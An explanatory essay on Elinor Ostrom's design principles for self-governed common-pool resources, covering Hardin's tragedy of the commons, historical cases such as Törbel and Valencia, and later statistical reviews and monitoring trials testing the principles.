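# Ostrom's design principles for self-governed commons, and whether they scale to global firms and states

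## What is a commons dilemma?

In a commons dilemma, several people use the same resource and each gains by taking more of it, but all would be better off if all took less. Fishing grounds, pastures, forests and irrigation canals are the usual examples. In the 1960s and 1970s, most economists and ecologists who wrote about such resources expected the users to ruin them unless a government or a private owner took control. Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), an American political scientist at Indiana University, gathered evidence that users often prevent this by making and enforcing their own rules, and she shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for that work. She summarized what the lasting cases had in common in eight "design principles".

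### Four kinds of goods

Two properties of a resource create the conditions for a commons dilemma. Subtractability means that what one person takes is no longer available to anyone else, as when a boat catches a cod. Difficulty of exclusion means that keeping people away from the resource is expensive, as it would be to fence off a stretch of sea. A resource with both properties is called a common-pool resource.

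Economists had long divided goods into private goods, which are subtractable (one person's use leaves less for others) and easy to keep from others, and public goods, which are neither. In 1977 Elinor Ostrom and her husband, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, proposed treating the two properties separately, which gives four kinds of goods.

| | Easy to exclude people | Hard to exclude people |
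| --- | --- | --- |
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private goods, such as food or clothing | Common-pool resources, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin |
| **One person's use leaves as much for others** | Toll goods, such as a theatre or a private club | Public goods, such as national defence or a weather forecast |

The boundaries between these types of goods are not sharp, and they can shift. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of rangeland, which was very expensive to close to other people's cattle until barbed wire became available. It also distinguishes a resource from the units that people take out of it. A fishery is a common-pool resource because it is hard to control who fishes there, but the catch becomes a private good once a boat has landed it, because it is then easy to control who gets the fish. This combination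 encourages overuse, since a fisher can sell the whole catch at the market price but bears only part of the loss from a shrinking stock. Similar reasoning applies to a river or an atmosphere into which people discharge waste, except that overuse there means putting too much in.

Besides limiting what each person takes, the users of a fishery need somebody to set the limits, watch the boats and deal with cheats. The resulting rules are a public good because they protect the fishery for every user, including those who didn't help make or enforce them. Each user therefore has a reason to leave that work to the others, which economists call free riding.

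### Hardin's pasture

The best-known account of the dilemma is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), in which the American biologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to imagine a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, which Hardin valued at nearly +1. The harm from overgrazing is shared by all the herders, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

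Hardin allowed that open grazing might work tolerably for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people and animals low. The trouble starts when the land is full. Suppose ten herders share a full pasture, and an extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1 unit but does 2 units of damage, spread equally among the herders. The owner bears 0.2 of the damage and comes out 0.8 ahead, while the herders as a group are 1 worse off.

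Others had seen the problem before Hardin, among them Aristotle, the English economist William Forster Lloyd in 1833 and the economist H. Scott Gordon, who analysed fisheries in 1954. Hardin used the pasture only as an illustration. His main subject was human population growth, and *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) recounts that he denied families should be free to decide how many children to have. Economists who took up the article mostly dropped the population argument and kept the phrase "tragedy of the commons".

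Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience. In a later encyclopedia entry for the economics website Econlib, he argued that people who hold back notice they are losing ground to someone who does not, and some of them then stop holding back. He recommended coercion agreed to by a majority of the people affected, and his examples included taxes, parking meters and laws against bank robbery. Such coercion is much more severe when it limits family size than when it limits parking.

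### The trap as a game

Theorists often recast Hardin's pasture as a prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory. The police hold two accomplices. If both keep silent, they get light sentences. If both inform on each other, they get long ones. If only one informs, that one goes free or nearly so and the other gets the heaviest sentence. Each is better off informing whatever the other does, so two self-interested prisoners both inform and do worse than if both had kept silent.

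In *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) illustrates the same structure with two herders who share a meadow. If both keep to half of what the meadow can feed, each earns 10. If both graze as many animals as they like, each earns 0. If only one keeps to half, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. Each herder therefore does better by overgrazing, whether the other holds back (11 rather than 10) or not (0 rather than −1).

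If both herders overgraze, they are in what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A herder who alone switched to restraint would go from 0 to −1, so neither switches. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either herder could go from 10 to 11 by overgrazing. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. The herders can be stuck at 0 even when both know they could each get 10, because getting there requires both to switch, and each needs some reason to believe the other will.

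Not every shared resource has these payoffs. Dietz and colleagues report an argument by the economist C. Ford Runge about poor villages, where families have lived side by side for generations and expect to go on doing so. Runge thought that most users there would prefer to limit their use as long as the others did too. If he is right, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and the villagers' problem is to assure one another that they will hold back, which is much easier to solve than the problem Hardin posed. Dietz and colleagues also conclude that Hardin's prediction holds when people meet once and cannot communicate, but need not hold when they meet repeatedly with no known end.

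### Two remedies

Writers of the time drew two rival policies from the theory. One was to divide the resource into private property, so that each owner would bear the full loss from overusing it. The other was for the state to control use through taxes and subsidies or direct limits. Ostrom quoted supporters of each policy calling it the "only" way to avoid ruin, and pointed out that they could not both be right.

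Ostrom's meadow example shows what state control needs to work. Suppose an agency fines every overgrazing herder 2 units and never makes a mistake. Overgrazing now brings 9 instead of 11 if the neighbour holds back, and −2 instead of 0 if the neighbour overgrazes too, so restraint is the better choice either way. But if inspectors judge correctly only 70 percent of the time, they let off three in ten overgrazers and fine three in ten herders who kept to the limit. Overgrazing is then the better choice again, by 9.6 to 9.4 if the neighbour holds back, and both herders end up at −1.4, which is worse than having no agency. With a fine of 2, inspectors have to be right more than 75 percent of the time. A larger fine would lower that threshold (a fine of 10 requires just over 55 percent), but it would also do more harm to herders who are wrongly fined. The exact threshold matters less than what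 the agency must know to reach it, namely how many animals the meadow can feed and who is overgrazing.

If the meadow is divided, the owners must build and guard fences. If the rain falls on one half this year and on the other half next year, each owner in turn has too little grass, whereas sharing the meadow would have spread the risk. Fish and flowing water cross property boundaries, and Hardin conceded that nobody could readily fence the air, so he proposed laws and taxes to control pollution.

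### Open access and common property

Another problem is that Hardin's herders start with no rules, so nobody can turn a newcomer away and nobody has a quota. A resource with no rules about who may use it is called open access. Common property belongs to a defined group that can exclude outsiders and regulate its members. In *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, the economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975) objected that their colleagues had been calling open access "common property". "Common property is not 'everybody's property'", they wrote, since the word "property" means nothing if the owners cannot keep anyone out.

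On the grazing commons of Europe, the season opened and closed on the same dates for everyone. Villagers had to feed their animals from their own fodder at night and outside the season, which limited the size of their herds. Where this did not prevent overgrazing, users received quotas, such as one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese, which the English called stinting. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop deny that overgrazing ended the commons of Great Britain. In their account, feudal lords enclosed the land because sheep and more intensive farming had become profitable, often without compensating the displaced peasants.

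"Common-pool resource" describes the resource itself, while "common property" describes one way of governing it. The same fishery could be open to all, or belong to a village, a state or a company. Frischmann and colleagues criticize Hardin for confusing the resource with its governance and for treating open access as the only way to share it.

The confusion also led to harmful policy. Governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India took over forests that villages had long owned and regulated, on the theory that villagers could not look after them. Nationalisation replaced common property with open access. According to Ostrom, agencies in some such countries issued elaborate regulations, could not hire enough foresters to enforce them, and paid the foresters they had so little that bribes became a normal supplement to their wages.

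In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) wrote that, to judge from his critics, his "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". He now held that a managed commons might work or fail, and that only an unmanaged one was sure to end in ruin. This concession settles much of the dispute over history, but Hardin still differed from Ostrom because he described a managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise, which left out users who manage the resource themselves.

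### Ostrom's reply

Ostrom objected to comparing people who share a commons to the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma. The suspects are kept apart and cannot change the sentences they face, whereas fishers who share a harbour can talk and agree on new rules that change what each would gain by cheating. Some groups manage this, but others fail because their members distrust one another, powerful people profit from the existing disorder, or the authorities forbid local rules. Ostrom therefore treated whether a group is trapped in the dilemma as an empirical question, because theorists who assume the answer won't look for the conditions that determine it.

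One of Ostrom's examples was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, studied by the ecologist Fikret Berkes. In the early 1970s, its hundred or so fishers were competing for the best spots, at times violently. Members of the local cooperative spent more than ten years experimenting with a rota. Every September the fishers listed the usable sites, spaced so that one boat's nets would not block the fish from the next, and drew lots for them. Each day until January every boat moved one site to the east, and after January one site to the west, which gave all of them an equal chance at the migrating stocks. A boat that went to a good site out of turn would meet the crew whose turn it was, so the fishers could enforce the rota as they worked. The state also had a role. National law gave cooperatives a say in local arrangements, and the fishers deposited their signed list with the mayor and the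 gendarmes each year.

Ostrom also let the herders in her two-herder game negotiate a contract before putting any animals on the meadow. The contract divides the grazing equally, and the herders hire someone to enforce it. Both will sign as long as each one's share of the enforcement cost is below 10, which is how much more each earns when both show restraint than when both overgraze. Because the contract binds neither herder until both agree, neither can end up worse off than without one. Ostrom called this "no panacea" because the herders may misjudge what the meadow can bear, and the enforcer may fail to enforce the contract. The model also assumes that there is an enforcer to hire, which is reasonable in a country with courts and arbitrators but much less so between countries.

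This last point matters because people have applied the herders' dilemma to far larger actors. Hardin extended his argument to the oceans and the atmosphere. Ostrom noted that others had used it to explain acid rain, failures of international cooperation and even overspending by the United States Congress. People now apply the same reasoning to the companies and states competing to build advanced AI. If these actors are trapped like the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, only a power above them could stop the damage, and no such power exists for states. But they might be able to stop it themselves if they can agree on rules, as the fishers of Alanya did.

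Ostrom's evidence came from much smaller settings. Her 1990 study covered only renewable resources that each lay within one country and had 50 to 15,000 users, who depended on them for a large part of their income. She also left out cases in which the users could do major harm to outsiders or form a cartel large enough to move the market price. She chose these limits because she wanted settings in which people had strong reasons to organise and a researcher could see how they did it. Her study therefore leaves open whether what works for a hundred boats in one bay can also work for a few global firms, or for states with no authority above them.

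## What did long-lasting commons have in common?

By the 1980s, anthropologists, historians, engineers and economists had described many villages that managed a shared forest or canal well, but they wrote for colleagues in their own fields and seldom compared findings. To pool their findings, Ostrom's team screened more than 500 case studies and kept the few that recorded who the users were, what rules they followed and how the resource fared. That left 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. The team spent more than two years just on the manual for coding these cases in a comparable form.

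Ostrom had planned to use statistics on the coded cases to find out which rules went with success, but there were too many kinds of rule. The team counted 27 kinds of boundary rule, which determine who may use a resource (such as residents of a village or members of an organisation), and 112 kinds of choice rule, which determine what a user may do. Most of the choice rules combined a formula for where, when or how people could harvest with a basis for applying it, such as the land each person held, past use or a lottery. No particular rule explained success, and the rules that went with it differed from place to place. During a sabbatical in Germany in 1988, Ostrom stopped looking for such a rule and asked what the lasting systems shared at a more general level.

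Irrigation in eastern Spain shows the difference between specific rules and the general principle behind them. Around Valencia, farmers took water in a fixed order, each for as long as the crops needed it. In Murcia and Orihuela, which are drier, each farmer had a fixed period. Alicante has had a large dam since 1594, so its farmers could know roughly how much water an hour would bring, and they bought hours at a Sunday auction. The three rules differ, but each suits the local water supply.

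Ostrom (1990) turned the regularities she found at this level into the eight design principles of *Governing the Commons*. She drew them from other researchers' accounts of commons in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines, some of which had lasted more than 500 years.

### Cows, water and winter fodder

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep, dry slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. The anthropologist Robert Netting studied its history using documents that go back to 1224. Families owned their gardens, grain plots and most of the hay meadows, while the village held the high summer pasture, the forest and the wasteland in common. In 1483 the residents signed articles that kept outsiders off the common land. Even someone who bought land in Törbel had no right to graze animals or fell timber on the commons unless the existing members agreed.

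A 1517 rule barred any citizen from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Netting found the villagers still enforcing it more than four centuries later. The rule was easy to check because hired herders looked after all the cows together, and somebody had to count them on arrival anyway to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. A local official fined anyone who went over the limit and kept half the money. The cattle owners met every year to discuss the rules and elect officials, and families with more cows usually owed more work or higher fees for the pasture's upkeep.

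The villagers had used common and private ownership side by side for at least five centuries, so Netting rejected the idea that the common pasture was simply a relic from before private property. They kept land in common where its yield per hectare was low, unreliable and hard to improve, and where using it well took a large area and many people.

The farmers around Valencia share the Turia, a river that seldom carries enough water for everyone. In 1435, 84 farmers from two of its canals met in a monastery to approve rules for sharing and maintaining them. When Ostrom wrote, the farmers on each of seven canals still elected a chief officer, the syndic, every two or three years, and he had to farm land on the canal. In the usual low-water season, farms received water in a fixed order, and a farmer who was not ready at his gate had to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the syndic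 gave priority to the crops that needed water most.

Hired guards patrolled the ditches, and the next farmer in line usually watched too. Disputes went to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a court of syndics that had met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. It sat without lawyers and ruled immediately, and the syndic whose canal was involved took no part in the decision.

Books of fines from Castellón, a similar irrigation district nearby, give a rough idea of how well people kept such rules. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water out of turn. The roughly 200 recorded thefts amount to 0.8 percent of those 25,000 chances. The number of chances is a guess and the guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times as many thefts would be only 3.2 percent. The usual fine was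 a few pennies at most, although the rules allowed much more.

The political scientist Margaret McKean studied three Japanese villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka, whose people cut thatch, fodder and firewood on the surrounding mountains. Rights to the common land belonged to households, and a household could not split in two without the village's permission, so a family did not get more grass by having more children. An assembly, usually of household heads, made the rules. The village headman announced the first day of harvest for each plant. For winter fodder, one village let each household send only one adult, who waited for the temple bell and then cut in line with the neighbours. When the grass had dried, the villagers tied it into equal bundles and drew lots for them.

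Since the mountain was closed for most of the year, anyone found there out of season was obviously breaking the rules. Most of the villages hired "detectives" who patrolled daily on horseback, in pairs. A detective might settle a small offence by demanding cash and sake for his own use. Offenders also lost what they had cut, and had to pay the village to get their tools and horses back. The worst cases could end in ostracism or banishment. One detective in Hirano found thirty people, including the heads of some leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable trellises before opening day. They believed the headman had set the date too late and they would lose their crops. They still had to pay, but the village took a donation to its school instead of the usual sake.

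McKean estimated that Japanese villages held about 12 million hectares in common between 1600 and 1867 and about 3 million in the 1980s. Many villages had sold, leased or divided their common land. She had not yet found a commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still held in common.

### A fragile fishery and two failed ones

The fishery at Alanya in Turkey, with its daily rota of fishing sites, was a much younger arrangement. The fishers easily settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse. Ostrom admired the rota but rated it "fragile" because nothing limited the number of boats and the fishers had no regular forum for changing the rules. Neither gap had mattered yet, since there were still enough good sites for everyone.

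At Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka, the same gap ruined a scheme at least as clever. The anthropologist Paul Alexander lived there for two years around 1971. Crews of about eight hauled half-mile nets from a beach with room for only two nets at a time. The fishers worked out a sequence that gave every net its turn at the better spots and at dawn, when catches were biggest. Three men were murdered in the village during Alexander's stay, but he never saw a dispute over whose turn it was.

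The sequence dated from a time when there were about 20 nets. Each net had eight owners, so a man with one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If his two sons inherited that share jointly, each would get 1/320. But if one son kept the inherited share and the other bought a share in a new, twenty-first net, there would be 168 shares and each brother would have a full one. Leaving aside the cost of the net, this would nearly double what each brother earned and reduce every other shareholder's earnings by about 5 percent.

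A 1933 law capped the number of nets at those already in use, which was 32 at Mawelle, but officials did not enforce it. As a new road and an ice factory opened up the market for fresh fish, the number climbed to 71 by 1945. The fishers petitioned for a limit, which was set at 77 in 1946. Later, local men with friends in politics had more nets registered. In 1966 the fishers fought at sea over the newest 24 nets, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure those nets got their turns. By 1971 the village owned about 100 nets, where 20 or 30 would have been enough, and the average net went into the water seven times that year.

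Bodrum, about 400 kilometres west of Alanya, had done well until the 1970s. Then the government encouraged some fishers to build trawlers but rarely enforced the rule that trawlers stay three miles offshore. By 1983, six groups were competing for the same fish, from small-boat fishers to charter operators feeding their customers. A cooperative had tried to mediate between them but folded.

### The eight principles

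Ostrom derived seven principles that held in all of her lasting cases and an eighth that held in the larger, more complex ones. Later researchers split principles 1, 2 and 4 into two lettered parts each.

1. Clearly defined boundaries. Everyone knows who may use the resource (1A) and where it begins and ends (1B). Otherwise, users who hold back may simply be leaving more for newcomers. Törbel's articles of 1483 addressed this problem, and Mawelle never solved it.

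2. Rules that fit. Limits on use suit the local conditions (2A), and people who get more of the benefit also bear more of the cost (2B). Rules that ignore the terrain or the water supply waste the resource, while rules that load the costs on the wrong people seem unfair and lose support. In the northern Philippines, nine irrigation associations jointly maintain a dam of bamboo, leaves and sand, which the river destroys every year and sometimes three or four times. Three associations supply 48 percent of the labour and materials and get 55 percent of the water. Another three supply 30 percent and get 25, and the remaining three supply 22 percent and get 20.

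3. Collective-choice arrangements. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. They are often the first to notice when a rule no longer works. In *Reformulating the Commons* (2000), Ostrom adds that users who think a rule costs them too much, and who cannot get a hearing, may just start to cheat. How the group makes its decisions also matters. When wages rose in Switzerland, villages that needed unanimity to change their rules adapted more slowly than the others.

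4. Monitoring. The people who check on the users (4A) and on the state of the resource (4B) are users themselves or answer to them. Even users who support a rule are sometimes tempted to break it, and an outside inspector may not care much whether they do. Valencia's guards worked for a syndic whom the farmers could vote out. In Törbel's forest, nobody could fell a tree until the village forester had marked it as ready.

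5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start low and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. A heavy fine for one lapse in a bad year can turn a reliable member against the whole system, but a persistent offender needs to face something worse than a few pennies. The Japanese penalties ran all the way from a bottle of sake to banishment.

6. Conflict-resolution mechanisms. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home. Even a simple rule leaves room for argument. If every household owes one person for a day's work on the canal, can it send a child under ten? Do four hours count as a day? If some households get away with this, the others will stop sending their strongest workers, and before long only children and old people will turn up. Valencia's farmers could take such quarrels to the Thursday court.

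7. Minimal recognition of rights to organise. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Without this, anyone who dislikes a local rule can go over the neighbours' heads, as the men with political friends did at Mawelle. The Philippine associations took no chances. When a new water code reserved water rights for individuals and legal persons, they registered their federation as a corporation.

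8. Nested enterprises. Where a commons is part of a larger system, its users organise in layers, with small units inside bigger ones. The farmers on one ditch can decide who cleans it, but they cannot decide how a whole river is shared. In Valencia, the seven syndics met to agree when all the canals should switch to low-water rules. Overgrazing was rare in the Swiss Alps, but some of the reported cases were on pastures that several villages shared without any common set of rules.

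### Not a recipe

Ostrom used "design principle" to mean a feature that helps explain why an institution lasted and why generations of users kept following its rules. The users themselves had not worked from a list of principles. Ostrom called her list "quite speculative" and was not yet willing to argue that the principles were necessary for success. She later thought "best practices" might have been a less confusing name, although it sounds, if anything, even more like advice. *Ostrom Design Principles*, a short summary from the Ostrom Workshop, the research centre she co-founded at Indiana, also uses the phrase "best practices".

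Ostrom had also picked her main cases because they had survived. The features they shared may not explain their survival, since failed commons might have had the same ones. To check, she looked for the principles in the failed and fragile cases in her book. None of the failures had more than three of the eight principles. Mawelle had well-fitting rules and good monitoring, while Bodrum had only weak recognition by the state. The fragile cases, including Alanya, fell in between. This is real evidence that the list identifies something failed commons lack, but there were only about a dozen cases, and Ostrom knew how each had turned out when she scored it.

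Few successful commons match the list completely. In *Governing the Commons for two decades*, a review of the research that followed the book, Berge and van Laerhoven (2011) stress that the most successful commons only "tend to" follow the principles, and that each principle can hold to a greater or lesser degree. They still consider the principles more useful than specific rules, because commons are so diverse that a rule that works in one may be useless in another.

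### Irrigation run by farmers and by governments

Irrigation systems are easier to compare than fisheries or forests because they all deliver water, and in many countries farmers own some and a government agency owns others. The political scientist Shui Yan Tang used the 47 coded cases to compare the two kinds in *Institutions and Collective Action in Irrigation Systems*. By Ostrom's later count, 18 of the 25 farmer-managed systems performed well, or 72 percent. She gave inconsistent figures for the 12 government systems, reporting that 40 percent performed well but also that seven did, which would be 58 percent. The farmer-managed systems did better on either figure, though with so few systems the gap could be due to chance. Tang also found that rule-following made a large difference to whether there was enough water, whoever had made the rules.

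A larger comparison comes from Nepal, where farmers have long had the authority to form water associations and build and run their own canals. Wai Fung Lam (1998), whose results Ostrom summarizes, compared the physical condition of 150 systems, the water that reached farmers in different seasons and the productivity of the land. Lam used multiple regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The farmers' systems did significantly better on all three measures. Who governed a system explained more of the variation than its physical size, its terrain or the number of farmers.

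The government systems should have had the engineering advantage. International aid agencies had paid for their modern construction, while farmers typically diverted the river with mud, trees and stones and had to keep repairing what they built.

To test whether the farmers' systems did better only because they were smaller, the researchers added larger farmer-run systems and smaller government ones to the sample, which eventually grew to 229 systems. The farmer-run systems still did better.

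But nobody assigned these systems to farmers or agencies at random. Regression can correct for slope and size, but not for unmeasured differences. For example, agencies may have tended to take on the rivers that farmers had found hardest to manage. The comparison also supports the design principles only indirectly. Ostrom reports that the farmer-owned systems in Nepal had most of them, but Lam compared two kinds of management, so his results cannot show which principles made the difference, or whether the farmers did better for some other reason.

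## Do the eight principles predict success?

By 2010, researchers had described enough fisheries, forests and canals to test the principles one at a time. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers 91 relevant studies published since Ostrom's book, although 31 of them never mention the principles.

They first rated how far each study supported the list, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical works averaged only 2.33, while 46 detailed case studies averaged 3.85 and eight statistical studies 3.50. Much of the criticism therefore came from general arguments about the principles, and much less from reports on a particular forest or fishery. But the average is little help in judging individual principles, since a study could support the list as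 a whole with evidence for only two or three of them.

### One principle at a time

To test the principles, Cox and colleagues used the 77 separate cases described in the detailed studies. Each case was one or more communities managing a single resource, or a few closely related ones. They counted a case as a success if the author reported good environmental management over the long term, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown. They split principles 1, 2 and 4 into two parts each, which made eleven principles in all. For each case, they marked every principle as present or absent, or left it blank if the description omitted it or was too vague.

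In 63 cases, the team could judge both whether the group of users had clear boundaries and whether the community succeeded. Of the 39 communities with clear boundaries, 31 succeeded (79 percent), compared with 2 of the 24 without them (8 percent). In total, 53 cases fit the theory (successes with clear boundaries and failures without) and 10 go against it.

The phi coefficient summarizes such a table in one number, which is 0 if the two things are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. Its numerator is the product of the two supporting counts (31 × 22 = 682) minus the product of the two contrary counts (2 × 8 = 16), which is 666. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the four totals (33, 30, 39 and 24), which is about 963. Phi is therefore 666/963, or 0.69.

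| Principle | Successes among cases with it | Successes among cases without it | Phi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A. Clear user boundaries | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 0.69 |
| 1B. Clear resource boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 0.31 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 0.74 |
| 2B. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.63 |
| 3. Users help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 0.47 |
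| 4. Somebody monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 0.59 |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 0.79 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.40 |
| 6. Cheap, quick conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 0.43 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 0.31 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 0.26 |

(Cox and colleagues recommended a different split of principle 4 for future work, into watching the users, 4A, and watching the resource, 4B. The table shows the split they tested.)

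Every principle went with success more often than not. Accountable monitors had the strongest link to success, and only one of the 28 cases that had them failed. Nested enterprises had the weakest, because 13 of the 20 failures also had layers of organisation. Nesting was also the only principle whose link was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If nesting were unrelated to success, a link at least this strong would appear by chance about 6.5 percent of the time.

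The 5 percent threshold is lenient when someone runs eleven tests at once, since each test is another chance for a fluke. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.45 percent. Six of the eleven results still pass: user boundaries, both halves of principle 2, participation in changing the rules, and both halves of principle 4. Resource boundaries, graduated sanctions, conflict resolution, the right to organise and nesting do not.

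The weak result for nesting matters for scaling up because people rely on this principle most when they propose to extend Ostrom's findings from a village to an ocean. Cox and colleagues thought it plausible that nesting would help at higher levels of government, along with conflict resolution, participation and a fair match between costs and benefits, but their data included no large systems to test this. Their coding may understate the benefit of nesting. Nearly every village belongs to some larger organisation on paper, so 40 of the 51 cases counted as nested, and this may be weak evidence that the layers did anything useful.

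### Principles in combination

Testing the principles one by one can mislead. If communities with good monitoring also tend to have clear boundaries, both will correlate with success even if only one helps. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, therefore re-examined 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries) to see which principles occurred together. They also defined success more strictly, so a healthy resource was not enough if its users were in conflict or did not trust one another. By this definition, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed.

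Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles, and failed cases had 4.3. Baggio and colleagues write that every case with ten or eleven principles succeeded, but their breakdown by resource gives success rates for that group of 100 percent for fisheries, 86 percent for irrigation systems and 83 percent for forests. Among cases with fewer than six principles, 30 percent of the irrigation systems, 20 percent of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. Even with the discrepancy, the number of principles separates successes from failures fairly well.

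Baggio and colleagues found it much harder to identify which combinations of principles are enough for success. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which searches for sets of yes-or-no conditions that go with an outcome. The method needs complete information, which only 27 of the 69 cases had. Those 27 yielded four combinations that led to success, but each contained nine or ten of the eleven principles, so the result barely narrowed the list. The team then ran the analysis twice more on all 69 cases, treating every blank first as "absent" and then as "present". The combinations did not hold up well, and the team warns against reading them as general formulas.

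Principle 2 had the strongest support. Rules that fit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions, were common in the successes and rare in the failures for all three types of resource. Graduated sanctions came next, although they had scored only 0.40 in the earlier review.

Baggio and colleagues also found that the most useful principles depended on how much the resource moves. Monitoring mattered more for forests and canals, and user boundaries more for fisheries. This is plausible because a farmer who runs short of water at the end of a canal can look upstream, but nobody can see what every boat is doing far out at sea. When users cannot watch one another, controlling who gets in becomes more important. The idea is useful for larger commons, but the evidence for it is thin. The team treated fisheries as one group and did not separate oysters, which stay put, from tuna.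 In 13 of the 20 fisheries, they also could not tell whether the monitors answered to the users, so monitoring may look less important at sea partly because of missing data.

Three people coded each case, and the team compared the results with the 2010 coding. Because of the discrepancies, the team called for better coding guidelines and for every review of this kind to publish how often its coders agree. The totals show some of the difference. Cox and colleagues found enough information to judge resource boundaries in only 42 of the cases with a clear outcome, whereas Baggio and colleagues judged them in all 69 and found them in 60. For the match between benefits and contributions, the numbers were 22 and 51. The second team was evidently more willing to infer a principle from a description that did not mention it.

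### Does any of this show cause?

Both reviews depend on what earlier researchers chose to study and publish. A commons that gets by with some overuse and some quarrels makes a less interesting article than one that has lasted for centuries or collapsed. Cox and colleagues also left the outcome blank where it was mixed. Leaving out these middling cases tends to make the difference between success and failure look clearer than it is.

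Another problem is that the information about the principles and the outcome came from the same text, usually by the same author. Someone who has just watched a fishery collapse may be quick to notice that its boundaries were vague, while someone describing a thriving fishery may not mention that its boundaries were vague too. This would produce a correlation even if boundaries made no difference. However, studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them about as strongly as studies that set out to evaluate them (3.97 against 3.60, a difference that could easily be chance), which is mild evidence that the pattern is not just the work of authors looking for confirmation.

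The answer also depends on what counts as having a principle. One study that Cox and colleagues reviewed, by Rucha Ghate and Harini Nagendra, compares three forest communities in Maharashtra, India. All three had graduated sanctions in their rules, but only the successful one applied them strictly. A researcher who classified the communities by their written rules would conclude that sanctions made no difference. Classifying them by practice would lead to the conclusion that sanctions determined success, but it would also come close to defining the principle as "sanctions that work".

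The condition of a commons may also affect which principles its users adopt. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre studied 95 community forests in the Indian Himalaya in 2006 and found that the ones with guards were in worse condition. Cox and colleagues report that Agrawal and Chhatre thought villagers were more likely to hire guards and impose fines when their forest was already in poor shape. An earlier study in another part of the Himalaya had found the opposite correlation, with forests doing better the more months a guard worked. Reverse causation can also make the principles look more effective than they are, because a village with a rich forest can more easily afford a guard and has less to fight about at its meetings.

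Or a third factor may produce both the principles and the success. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued in 1992 that Ostrom's successful groups were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors", and that this was why they could set up such rules. If they are right, copying the rules to a group without this mutual vulnerability may achieve nothing. Outside forces also matter. A study of 48 irrigation communities in south India found less cooperation where people had closer ties to towns and markets. In Papua New Guinea, reefs near markets were more likely to have lost their most valuable fish. Cox and colleagues accepted that the principles are incomplete for this reason, and recommended reading them as factors that make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

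More recent comparisons still face this difficulty. *Equitable governance underpins effective conservation* (2023), a briefing from the London research institute IIED, cites growing evidence that conservation has better ecological results where Indigenous peoples and local communities have real control, but adds that few studies have established causality.

### Trials of community monitoring

The best way to test whether a principle causes success is to introduce it in randomly chosen communities and compare them with the rest. Random selection should make the two groups alike in trust, wealth and the state of their forests, apart from chance differences. In *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) did this for monitoring in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, introducing it in 400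 communities and using another 347 for comparison.

The resources were forests in three of the countries, groundwater in two and polluted surface water in Chinese cities. Local people in each place were trained and paid to monitor the resource and report to their neighbours for at least a year. Purohit reports in a policy brief of the same title that at least 80 percent of the communities in five of the six countries monitored the resource every quarter.

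Slough and colleagues combined the six trials and found that monitoring reduced use of the resources and increased people's satisfaction with them and knowledge about them, all by "modest amounts". The effect on use was largest where the damage had been worst. Monitoring's effect on people's willingness to look after the resource was inconsistent, positive in Liberia but negative in Peru.

Ceará, a dry state in north-eastern Brazil, was the exception on uptake. Few of the 80 communities that were offered monitoring took it up properly, and the rate fell over the year. Groundwater is hard to observe, and the sensors did not work in every well. The researchers' follow-up, *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* (2021), identifies other obstacles. Uptake was less likely where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate, where people had other sources of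 water and where the supply varied little. Some of these communities may have judged correctly that monitoring was not worth the trouble. But the difficulty with coordination is more worrying, because communities that cannot coordinate most need help.

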